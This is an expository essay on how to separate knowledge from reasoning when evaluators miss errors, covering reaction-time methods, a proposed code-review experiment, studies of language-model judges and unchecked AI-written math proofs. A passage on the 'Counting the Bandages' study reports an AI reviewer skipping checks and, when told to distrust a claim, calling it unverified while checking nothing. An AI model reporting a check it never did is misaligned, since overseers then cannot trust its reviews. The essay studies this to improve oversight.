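If one manipulation changes only *T*₁ and another changes only *T*₂, each adds the same amount of time whatever the level of the other. For example, Stafford, Ingram and Gurney asked people to name the ink colour of printed words. People took longer if the ink was pale or if the word named a different colour, and neither effect depended on the other. Sternberg's method predicts this if people first identify the colour, which takes longer with pale ink, and then retrieve its name, which takes longer if the word interferes.

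If a reviewer must both remember a rule and trace the code to catch an error, the chances of doing each multiply rather than add, as in the earlier two-stage example. Sternberg also gives examples of multiplication, including a 1958 experiment in which hunger and the frequency of food rewards had multiplicative effects on how fast rats pressed a lever. But he notes that averages multiply in this way only if the two contributions are uncorrelated. Suppose half of a group of reviewers always remember the rule and always finish the trace, while the other half have a 0.2 chance of each. The group's average chance is 0.6 for each step, and the product is 0.36. The actual detection rate is higher, (1 + 0.2 × 0.2)/2 = 0.52, because the reviewers who remember the rule are mostly the ones who can trace the code.

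### Objections to additive factors

In *Additive Factors Do Not Imply Discrete Processing Stages* (2011), Stafford and Gurney argued that the colour-naming results don't show that there are two stages. They simulated the task with and without separate stages. In a blog post, *It isn’t simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), Stafford explains that both kinds of system could produce either additive or non-additive effects. He thinks that psychologists who infer stages from additive data commit a logical fallacy, because stages may not be the only thing that can cause the pattern.

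Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that additive data support the hypothesis of stages without proving it, as with any successful prediction. He also disputed that the effects in the single-stage simulation were additive. If they were, a contradictory word would add the same delay, compared with a neutral one, at all five strengths of colour. The added delays were 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 units.

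That seems to answer this simulation, but Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes a more general objection. To apply it to code review, suppose that only one thing about reviewers matters, their readiness. Reference material raises readiness by two units, an extra hour raises it by three, and each unit adds five percentage points to a detection rate that starts at 10%. The four groups then catch 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of errors, so the effects are additive even though there is only one process. If the detection rate instead rose by the square of the added readiness, in percentage points, the rates would be 10%, 14%, 19% and 35%. The same single process would then produce an interaction, so we can't infer the number of processes from either result.

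Henson proposes using two measures. Suppose reference material improves reviewers' scores on a knowledge test but not on a reasoning test, and extra time improves only their reasoning scores. Readiness alone can't explain this, because anything that raised it should improve both scores. The argument assumes only that a change in readiness always moves each score in a consistent direction. Henson and Sternberg both value this pattern, so pure measures are a better basis for an experiment on reviewers than detection rates alone.

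The additive-factor method also assumes that one stage ends before the next begins. *Reading Aloud* describes an alternative, cascaded processing, in which each process passes partial results to the next before it finishes. A reviewer probably traces a few lines, remembers a rule, and traces a few more, rather than remembering everything relevant before she starts to reason.

Sternberg replies that the rival models known to predict additive times also contain distinct processes, each affected by only one of the manipulations. These models weaken the evidence that the processes happen in order, but not the evidence that they are distinct. Inferring a shared process from an interaction is less safe. Sternberg notes in *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011) that manipulations of separate processes can still interact in their effect on reaction time if the processes run in parallel.

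Knowledge and reasoning are also hard to separate because a reviewer reasons with the rules she remembers. If she remembers fewer rules, her reasoning will look worse even if it works as well as ever. For cases like this, Sternberg advises measuring how well a process operates, not the material it receives. For a reviewer, that means giving her a printed list of all the rules she needs and seeing how far she can trace their implications.

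### Conditions for isolating a cause

An experiment on reviewers therefore has to meet four conditions before anyone can describe its results in terms of knowledge and reasoning:

- Each manipulation changes either knowledge or reasoning and leaves the other as it was.
- The experimenter measures knowledge and reasoning separately in every group, to check that this happened.
- The experimenter chooses the combination rule before seeing the results.
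- Reviewers in every group have some chance of catching the error, and some chance of missing it.

The experimenter needs to choose the combination rule before seeing the results, because whether two effects interact can depend on the scale. If she chose the scale afterwards, she could report whichever answer she preferred.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose an error violates a rule that reviewers can learn only from the reference material. Reviewers without the material can't find the error however long they have, so extra time helps only reviewers with the material. The experimenter would find a strong interaction between time and material, but her choice of task would have created it.

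One remedy is to teach every reviewer all the rules briefly, then give each reviewer further practice with only some of them. Everyone then has a chance of remembering the rule they need, but those who practiced it have a much better chance. This is better than letting the other reviewers work out the rule from the code or a manual, because those with more time would then learn more rules, and extra time would no longer be a selective manipulation.

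### A design for code reviewers

In the following design, professional programmers review code that uses Larder, an invented library that tracks a shop's stock. None of them has used Larder before, so none starts with a stored pattern for it. They still differ in general experience, but random assignment balances this across the groups on average.

Larder has 20 arbitrary rules, which nobody could guess from the code. For example, printing a label cancels every reservation. If a program reserves the last jar of honey for a customer, prints a label and then completes the sale, another customer may have bought the jar in the meantime.

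Every programmer begins with a 40-minute lesson that covers the basic commands and mentions each of the 20 rules once. They then practice for 20 minutes with one of two equally long sets of notes, each covering a different ten of the rules. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, get the set that covers the errors they will later see, and the rest get the other set. Each set is relevant for some programmers and irrelevant for others, so differences in how well the sets are written can't explain the results.

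The experimenter collects the notes before the review begins, so reading them takes no time away from the code. She also tells everyone that some of the programs contain an error, so the relevant notes don't act as a warning.

Each programmer reviews nine programs, with either three or nine minutes for each, again assigned at random. Those with three minutes give their verdict and then solve unrelated puzzles for six minutes, so that all sessions are the same length. Those with nine minutes can't move on early. They may still stop thinking, so the software records when they last scroll or type.

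Six of the programs contain one error each, and the errors differ in how many inferences they require from someone who knows the rule:

| Steps | What happens between the reservation and the sale | What the reviewer has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| One | The program prints a label | The label cancels the reservation |
| Two | The program calls a routine named *pack*, which prints a label | *Pack* prints a label, which cancels the reservation |
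| Four | The program calls *pack*, which calls *wrap*, which calls *tag*, which prints a label | *Pack* leads to *wrap*, *wrap* leads to *tag*, *tag* prints a label, and the label cancels the reservation |

There are two errors of each kind. All the programs have the same length and the same number of routines, so those with four-step errors don't have more code to read. Across programmers, each rule appears at every depth, in case some rules are easier to remember than others.

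The remaining three programs are correct. Without them, a programmer who reported an error every time would seem an excellent reviewer. Signal detection theory, another of Sternberg's examples, uses both correct reports and false alarms to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from her willingness to say yes. In the Larder experiment, a report counts as a catch only if the programmer names the rule and the line that breaks it, which also makes lucky guesses rare.

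After the review, all the programmers take two tests. The rule test covers all 20 rules and allows ten seconds per question. In the tracing test, the programmers read two new programs, with every relevant rule printed beside the code, and give the state of the stock after certain lines. They have the same three or nine minutes per program as before. The rule test comes first because the tracing test would give away some of its answers.

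If the manipulations are selective, the relevant notes will raise scores for the relevant rules on the rule test but leave tracing scores unchanged. The longer time limit will raise tracing scores but leave rule scores unchanged. Roberts needed the same four results from his rats.

### A combination rule for the design

Suppose *k* is the chance that a programmer remembers the rule when she needs it, and *r* is her chance of completing each step of the trace. If these chances are independent, she catches an error of *n* steps with probability

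*P* = *k* × *r*ⁿ.

Suppose the relevant notes raise *k* from 0.4 to 0.8, and the longer limit raises *r* from 0.7 to 0.9. The predicted detection rates are:

| Steps | Other notes, 3 minutes | Other notes, 9 minutes | Relevant notes, 3 minutes | Relevant notes, 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

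The relevant notes double the detection rate at every error depth and with either time limit, apart from rounding. The longer limit matters more for deeper errors, multiplying the detection rate by 1.3 for one-step errors and by 2.7 for four-step errors.

Comparing the three depths can help show whether the notes also make reasoning easier. A programmer who has practised the rule about labels may have more room in working memory for the trace, as the research on chunks suggests. If the notes therefore also raised *r* from 0.7 to 0.8 in the three-minute reviews, they would multiply detection by 2.3 for one-step errors and by 3.4 for four-step errors, because the benefit recurs at every step. A ratio that grows with depth would suggest that the notes had changed reasoning too, even if the tracing test had missed it.

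The sign can be misleading. If the best tracers also remember the most rules, they will make most of the catches on four-step errors and will need the notes least. The notes would then help less as depth increases, which could hide an effect on reasoning. The experimenter can check for this by comparing programmers with similar tracing scores.

### What the results would show

Each row of this table gives a possible result and the conclusion it would support.

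| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The notes affect only the rule test, and time affects only the tracing test | The experimenter changed knowledge and reasoning separately in this setting |
| The same, and the detection rates fit the combination rule | The notes improved detection through knowledge of the rules, and time improved it through tracing |
| The notes also raise tracing scores, or help more with deeper errors | Knowing the rules well made reasoning easier, so the benefit of the notes doesn't show that reasoning was already good enough |
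| The longer limit also raises rule scores | Extra time helped programmers remember rules, so its benefit is not due to reasoning alone |
| Both tests change as intended, but the notes multiply detection by more in the longer reviews | Knowledge and reasoning interact in a way the rule leaves out, or the rule is wrong |
| Both tests change as intended, but detection does not | Something else causes most of the misses, such as not looking for this kind of error |

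The result in the top row would refute the claim that every way of changing knowledge also changes reasoning, at least for newly taught rules. That result depends only on the two tests, so it doesn't require a combination rule.

Sternberg points out that these experiments test several hypotheses together, so a successful prediction supports all of them, but a failed one doesn't show which is false. If the notes raise tracing scores, for example, perhaps no manipulation could change knowledge alone, or perhaps this tracing test still depends too much on memory. The experimenter would have to try a different test or different notes before she could tell which explanation is right.

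### What the experiment would cost

Interactions are harder to measure than average effects, for reasons that the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose *N* people are divided equally among the four groups, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ within each group. The average effect of the notes compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

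√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction contrast is the effect of the notes in long reviews minus their effect in short ones. It combines four averages from a quarter of the sample each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

The random error in an estimated interaction is twice as large as in an estimated average effect. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an experimenter needs four times as many people to detect an interaction of the same size as the average effect, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large.

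For the Larder experiment, suppose each programmer's score is the share of the six errors she catches, with a standard deviation of 0.25. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result needs an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. If the relevant notes raise the average score by 0.10, the sample sizes are:

| Effect to detect | Size | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
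| Average effect of the notes | 0.10 | 196 |
| Interaction of equal size | 0.10 | 784 |
| Interaction half as large | 0.05 | 3,136 |

Each session lasts nearly three hours, so the last row would take more than 8,000 hours of programmers' time. The half-size case is plausible because, in the detection rates predicted by the combination rule, averaged over the three depths, the interaction contrast is also about half the average effect of the notes.

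An experimenter who uses only 196 programmers has a 10% chance of detecting the half-size interaction. Gelman calculates that significant positive results from such an experiment overestimate the true effect more than threefold on average, so an interaction of 0.05 would appear to be about 0.17.

Not every interaction requires such a large sample. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, from the MRC CBU, a Cambridge unit that studies cognition and the brain, argues that interactions in balanced experiments are as easy to detect as average effects if both have the same standardised regression coefficient. This is consistent with Gelman because it defines equal size differently. Equal coefficients mean that the difference between the two effects of the notes is twice their average. For example, if the notes add nothing in short reviews and 0.20 in long ones, the average effect is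 0.10, the interaction contrast is 0.20, and 196 programmers are enough to detect either. An experimenter can therefore use a fairly small sample to test whether knowledge is useless without time to apply it, but would need a much larger one to test whether knowledge is merely somewhat more useful with more time.

Showing that a manipulation had no effect on one of the tests also takes a large sample. Sternberg warns against concluding that an effect is absent just because it is not statistically significant. He recommends deciding in advance how small an effect has to be to count as none, and then checking that the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the tracing scores of 196 programmers also have a standard deviation of 0.25, and programmers with and without the relevant notes have exactly the same average. The 95% confidence interval would still run from −0.07 to 0.07, so the experimenter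 could not rule out that the notes improve tracing by almost as much as they improve detection in this example. With 3,136 programmers, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.02.

### Why the result would not apply to expertise

Even if the experiment succeeds and the relevant notes improve only knowledge of the rules, this would not show that the gift-card reviewer's knowledge of race conditions is equally separate from her reasoning. The notes add ten rules that programmers can practise in 20 minutes, while an experienced reviewer's schema for race conditions took years to build.

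Sternberg requires that a manipulation change how well a process works without adding, removing or replacing any part of it. The Larder notes could meet this requirement, since programmers with the relevant notes still have to trace the call from *pack* to *wrap* to *tag*. But after some years with Larder, a programmer might recognize the three calls as one familiar pattern and know at once that they print a label. Recognition would then have replaced most of the tracing, so her experience would have changed the task itself and not only her memory for the rules.

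In the combination rule, her experience would change *n* as well as *k*. With *r* at 0.7, a four-step trace succeeds 24% of the time. If she recognises the pattern and has only one step left, she succeeds 70% of the time, although she is no better at any single step. An experimenter who assumed that experience affected only *k* would attribute the whole improvement to remembering the rule.

A schema can also affect whether a reviewer looks for an error at all. The Larder programmers know that some of the programs contain errors, and the notes list the ten rules to think about. At work, an experienced reviewer has to decide for herself that a balance update deserves attention, perhaps because she has seen similar code fail. The experiment excludes this decision to keep it from distorting the results, so the results can't show how much it matters.

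To find out how long the separation lasts, researchers could randomly assign programmers to use Larder for a day, a month or a year, and then measure how well each group traces programs with all the rules printed. If tracing improved with experience of Larder but not with equal experience of another library, the experience would have changed reasoning as well as knowledge. The student S.F. needed hundreds of hours to build his chunks for digits, so an experiment lasting one afternoon could easily miss such a change.

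## Experiments with language models as evaluators

An experiment that would take 3,136 programmers nearly three hours each is far cheaper to run with a language model. A model can also review the same program under all four conditions with no memory of earlier runs. The experimenter can set the prompt separately from the reasoning budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model may use to write out its reasoning before it answers.

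An experimenter can change a model's prompt and its reasoning budget separately, but this may not separate knowledge from reasoning, because both settings may affect the same process. A page in the prompt can direct the model's attention or include some of the steps it would otherwise have to trace, as it can for a person. A larger budget lets the model trace more orders of events, but may also lead it to produce a relevant fact that a quick answer would have left out. Rerunning the model makes the four detection rates more precise but does not show what each setting changed.

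### Judges that check clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that check notes written by AI tools after medical consultations. They made about 300 flawed copies of just over a hundred correct notes, removing one fact, such as a patient's allergy, from each copy. The judge read the consultation transcript and scored the note. The researchers then calculated how often the flawed note scored below the intact one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight simple judges with no reasoning budget achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 when a note contained an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing.

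On 131 omissions held back for testing, the researchers tried adding a list of the transcript's facts to the prompt, raising the reasoning budget, and doing both:

| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No fact list | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Fact list | 0.634 | 0.699 |

The list alone adds 0.064 and the budget alone adds 0.100, but together they add only 0.129, so they may partly substitute for each other. However, both results with the list come from single runs, and three runs of the baseline ranged from 0.508 to 0.603, so the interaction could easily be chance.

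The rows and columns do not cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. Every fact on the list came from the transcript, which the judge already had. Other models had done part of the judge's work by picking out about 38 important facts and dropping the weak ones, much as the chatbot did part of the work for the essay writers in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues. The columns differ in more than the reasoning setting, because the researchers also raised the limit on the judge's output from 1,024 to 12,000 tokens when they changed that setting.

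Changing the form of the question helped more than either the list or high reasoning. When the judge had to say whether each listed fact was present or absent, instead of giving the whole note one score, it reached 0.786 with no reasoning budget. Fox and colleagues conclude that deliberation is "a real lever" but "not the mechanism". That seems right for the budgets they tried, since the judge stayed well below 0.786 even with both the list and high reasoning.

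They also attribute about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786 to the list and the rest to the separate verdicts. These shares come from counting the list's effect first, and the order can't be reversed because a judge can't give a verdict on each fact without a list of facts. As with Lewontin's mixer and bricklayer, the result can't be divided into separate contributions from each.

The judge's misses look most like the case where an evaluator never considers the question, because the allergy was in the transcript and comparing it with the note takes one step. Unlike "Does the note record the allergy?", "Is anything missing?" gives a judge no particular fact to compare.

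The budget's effect also depended on the prompt. It raised the score by 0.101 with the plain prompt but by only 0.013 with an elaborate one containing eight worked examples. The gain was 0.123 with a prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. Without a budget, that prompt scored 0.546, slightly below the plain one, probably because the judge had no room to write the list. With a budget, it matched the plain prompt on paired notes and became useful for checking single notes. In the full set, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. An experimenter who tested the prompt only without a budget would have concluded that it didn't help.

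The study calls for some caution because Fox works for a company that sells such judges, and because the researchers built their test by listing facts from transcripts, which is also how their best method works. They reply to the second concern that a cruder method, with its own prompts and its own list of facts, scored 0.801 on the same omissions.

### Rubrics and thinking on different tasks

Better evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated in a judge comes from a study that didn't set out to test this. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, asked small versions of the model Qwen 3 to choose the better of two answers. They gave the judge either a rubric, meaning written criteria for that kind of task, or a "thinking" mode in which it reasoned before choosing. The version with 1.7 billion parameters chose correctly in these percentages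 of cases:

| | Safety tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Rubric | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| Thinking mode | 71.7 | 86.9 |

The rubric helped only with safety, and thinking helped only with reasoning. This is close to the pattern Henson recommends looking for, which a single process can't easily explain. It makes sense that the rubric helped with safety, because the safety rubrics set out a policy, including what a correct refusal contains and when a refusal is excessive. A judge can't work out such a policy from the two answers, just as a code reviewer can't work out a convention of the trade from the code.

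The rubrics differed between tasks, which weakens the evidence because the ones for reasoning may have been less useful. Thinking mode also used different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. The pattern is less clear in the larger version, with 4 billion parameters, where thinking improved safety judgements by 3.5 points as well.

On difficult chat questions, the larger version scored 60.1% unaided, 70.3% when it saw a good answer from a stronger model, and 78.8% in thinking mode. Jayarao and colleagues did not report a score for the two kinds of help combined, so it's unclear from these figures whether the good answer and the thinking corrected the same mistakes. The good answer can also supply reasoning that the judge would otherwise have had to do, as well as knowledge.

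### References that judges reject and arguments they accept

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the correct reference with a false one. To follow the instructions, a judge had to mark an answer correct if it matched the false reference.

On science questions, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, graded 98.5% of answers correctly when given the true reference answer and 49.8% when given a false one chosen at random. Judges often rejected answers that clearly matched the reference they were given. This problem nearly vanished when the false reference agreed with the judge's own wrong answer, so the judges could do the comparison. What they had learned in training seems to have overridden the reference in the prompt.

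If a judge in an experiment disregards the reference material it is given, its detection of errors won't improve, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that missing knowledge wasn't the cause. Reasoning can also change how much a judge relies on the material. On the same science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points when the reference was false, while the thinking version lost 13.8. Increasing a judge's reasoning may therefore improve detection partly by getting the judge to use the knowledge it has been given.

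Lee and colleagues describe the weakness as common to all the judges they tested, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in the results they list, so the weakness isn't inevitable. It also isn't always a fault, because outside such an experiment, an evaluator who notices that the reference is wrong ought to say so.

Judges can also rely too heavily on what they are given. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares judges' verdicts with and without the reasoning that led to each answer. In one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B, a weak judge, accepted 57.8% of them when given only the answers and 88.0% when also given the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge, rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

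The working helped one judge and harmed the other, so its effect depends on the judge's ability, whatever scale is used. The estimates of the five types of miss assume that help never does harm, and the harm to the second judge violates that assumption.

But the stronger judge may have improved partly because it became more willing to reject answers. After seeing the working, it accepted 18.8% of answers instead of 43.0%, and it rejected more correct ones. A judge that rejected everything would have been right 76.8% of the time on these questions. On another set of factual questions, the same judge's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4% when it saw the working.

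### A reviewer that didn't look

Most of these experiments record only a judge's verdict, so researchers have to guess what the judge considered. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recorded it directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures for three companies, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. The companies published their accounts after the model's training data was collected, so the model could not have remembered the figures. The prompt equated each lookup with three minutes of work and each missed error with ten hours.

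In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure, a true error rate of 30%. Lijo gave the reviewer the same 40 briefs with three different statements about how often the drafter made errors:

| Stated error rate | Wrong briefs caught | Wrong briefs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, which was true | 12 | 0 |
| 3% | 3 | 9 |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat such claims as unverified | 5 | 7 |

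The reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed the error, and it had looked up no such line in any of the 16 misses. The false error rate therefore changed how much the reviewer looked up, but apparently not how it used what it found. When Lijo fixed the number of lookups instead, the reviewer caught none of the wrong briefs with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. These rates explained the extra misses without any further loss of accuracy.

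This experiment comes closer to changing only one of the two causes than the experiments with fact lists and references did, which was possible because software counted the lookups. The misses still can't be neatly classified as missing knowledge or limited reasoning. The reviewer lacked the correct figure, a knowledge deficit that a lookup would have fixed, but it also never made the comparison, which is a reasoning limit.

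Its arithmetic, however, was sound. At an error rate of 3%, accepting a brief unchecked loses an expected 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes, while checking all nine lines takes 27. A few lookups might have been better than none, but skipping a full check was reasonable given what the prompt said. Telling the evaluator the drafter's true record prevented every miss, so in that sense the cause was missing knowledge, though of the drafter rather than of finance. With more time to think, the evaluator could well have done the same calculation.

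Telling the model to distrust the stated rate helped little. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that instruction, the model called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing.

Lijo tested one reviewer model on planted errors, with the costs written into its prompt. A model that isn't told the costs might check differently. In a separate test, Lijo told the reviewer nothing about the drafter, and the reviewer checked every line of all 20 briefs.

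### Supplying the missing knowledge

Other researchers have tried to separate knowledge from reasoning in models that solve problems rather than judge answers. In *FinEval-KR*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) used 200 financial questions that each needed a single formula. They asked each question alone, then with the relevant variables and their values, then with the formula as well. When they left out any of this information, they added irrelevant text to keep the prompts similar in length.

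| | Question alone | With values | With values and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

Reading the table from left to right shows what happens when researchers supply key knowledge, and reading it in the other direction shows what happens when they remove it. Both readings use the same three conditions, so they don't confirm each other. Dou and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for success.

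The formula is knowledge, but picking out values already given in the question is at least partly reasoning. In one example, the model has to find the annual growth rate of an investment that grows from 50,000 to 67,000 yuan between the beginning of 2022 and 7 April 2025. The prompt with values gives the time as three years, which leads to the official answer of 10.24%. A model that counted the extra three months would get about 9.4% and be marked wrong, so the added "knowledge" includes the question writer's choice of how to count the time. For GPT-4o, supplying the values raised the score by 16 points, and then supplying the formula raised it by another 12.

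The researchers also built an automatic method for finding the cause of a wrong answer. A judge model identifies the first wrong step and the missing knowledge, and the solver tries again with that knowledge in its prompt. If the new answer is right, or goes wrong only at a later step, the method attributes the original error to missing knowledge. If the solver fails at the same step, the method attributes the error to reasoning.

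This method defines a cause by what would have fixed the error, but it doesn't account for errors that either knowledge or better reasoning would fix. It also doesn't test whether the solver would succeed by simply trying again, although a second attempt may succeed by luck. The supplied knowledge can also identify the mistake. In one case, a solver used an annual interest rate, and the judge supplied a note that the calculation needs the monthly rate, "not the annual interest rate". A textbook could contain that sentence, but the judge chose it after seeing the error, so it works much like a hint. Financial experts agreed with 93% of the method's attributions, but an expert who reads the same record can't tell whether another attempt would have been enough.

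Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested whether models fail even when they have the necessary knowledge. Six models read short clinical descriptions and decided whether a statement followed from them. In one, a patient with severe kidney disease took a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the statement predicted benefits, including protection for her kidneys. The models also answered true-or-false questions about the relevant knowledge. Their average accuracy was 0.918 on these questions and 0.25 on the main tasks.

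A model that recognises the danger of a drug but ignores it when judging a treatment is good evidence that having knowledge and using it are different. But the size of the gap between the two tasks is misleading, because the true-or-false question supplied the inference as well as testing the knowledge. It stated that the dose was harmful for this patient and explained why, so the model only had to agree. In the main task, the model had to think of the danger itself.

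Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In the question template, results from a trial with no comparison group count as contradicting the claim that the drug worked, but elsewhere Jullien and colleagues treat "neutral" as correct. Neutral fits their own definitions, since such results leave the claim open. If they scored by the template, they marked careful answers as wrong. They also used only ten items for each of four tasks, and repeating each item many times doesn't make up for having so few.

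These true-or-false questions help test whether a larger reasoning budget also improves recall. If it does, a judge may improve with more reasoning partly because it recalls knowledge it failed to retrieve before. The six models' listed scores on the knowledge questions average 0.92 both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On the main tasks, they average 0.23 with the instruction and 0.20 without it.

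This is only weak evidence that reasoning leaves recall unchanged. The knowledge scores had little room to rise, and three of the models reason before answering regardless of the prompt. Recognising a fact in a question is also easier than recalling it unprompted. Fox, Jayarao and Lee did not test recall separately at each level of reasoning in their experiments with judges, so they can't rule out that reasoning improved recall. This possibility matters least for the clinical notes, because the transcript already contained the facts about each patient, though stored medical knowledge could still have helped the judge decide which facts were important.

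### Why people may be different

The results with rubrics and lookups suggest that, in some models and tasks, an experimenter can change what an evaluator knows or looks at without much changing how well it reasons. Experiments on a model's internal workings could test this more directly. Wang and colleagues cite research by Meng and colleagues that changed single facts by editing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. An experimenter could use this method, which can't be applied to a human programmer, to add one Larder rule without putting a page in the prompt that hints at what to look for. The experimenter could then test whether the model's tracing had changed.

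But separating the two causes in models would not refute the argument about chunks, because that argument starts from the small size of human working memory. A model that checks a clinical note against a transcript has the full text of both in its prompt, so it doesn't have to fit the consultation into a few familiar patterns before comparing them. It may still fail to use some of that text, but stored patterns may not help it with this the way they help a person.

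Models also miss different errors than physicians do. Fox and colleagues mention an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, while the model judges were much worse at omissions. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that a remedy for a model's misses would work equally well for a physician's.

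Giving a model a reasoning budget also differs from giving a person an extra hour. The budget let the clinical judges write out intermediate steps, which a person with a pencil can already do. With an extra hour, a person could also remember old cases or run the program, but might lose interest.

Human reviewers and language models differ most in how they acquire expertise. Putting knowledge in a model's prompt is like handing a reviewer a page to read. The nearest equivalent of a reviewer's years of practice is the model's training, which can change what it knows and how it reasons at the same time. To learn whether expertise can be separated from reasoning even in models, researchers would have to vary the training and then test the resulting models with all the relevant facts in the prompt.

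## Why attribution fails when no one can confirm the error

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answers. Fox and colleagues had themselves removed the facts from the clinical notes, and Lijo had planted the wrong figures in the briefs. With superhuman AI work, meaning output that no available human expert can reliably judge unaided, there may be nobody who knows the right answer.

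If the cause of a missed error is whatever would have prevented the miss, then to find it, someone has to know that the work contained an error and that the evaluator's verdict is right after she gets help. The help also has to supply only the factor being tested. The researchers who studied chess players and doctors had correct answers to compare with, and even they found it hard to supply one factor at a time.

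### The October manuscripts

In mathematics, AI work is arriving faster than experts can judge it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the company's release, on 6 October 2026, of results on open problems from a model it had not made public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) puts the number of problems at 372. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

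Many of the proofs also came in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports Lean versions for about a third of the results, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, reports them for about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean versions, which may explain the difference.

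Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the serious error. If OpenAI is right, the withdrawals provide little evidence of how well outside experts can catch such errors.

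Experts have left much of the rest unjudged. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His forecast covers the collection as a whole and doesn't identify which manuscripts to distrust. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 groups of papers for new mathematical ideas and left their validity for further study.

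One of the October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which implies that there are none above 1/2. His proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean has "full confidence" in it. If the proof is correct, so is the October claim. But a faulty argument can have a true conclusion, so the October manuscript could still contain an error that its readers have missed.

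Even a formal proof of the same result may not settle whether a written argument contains an error. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the solution's Lean code didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Someone who approved the written argument could therefore have missed an error in it even if the theorem is true.

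### Misses that leave no record

An evaluator's miss becomes known when somebody looks at the same work again and sees more. Until then it counts as a correct approval.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify, a refereeing tool that runs on AI models, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived. If nobody had run the tool, the internal reviewers would have eleven approvals and no known misses.

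Human work has the same problem. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorem statements from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. Quanta Magazine reports that the company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising one very long proof. In both cases a later check was possible, and it showed that reviews thought to be successful had missed errors.

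Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many errors nobody has found. Suppose one checker finds 20 errors in a set of manuscripts and another, working independently, finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second checker found half of the first one's errors, so she presumably finds about half of all errors, and there should be 15/0.5 = 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

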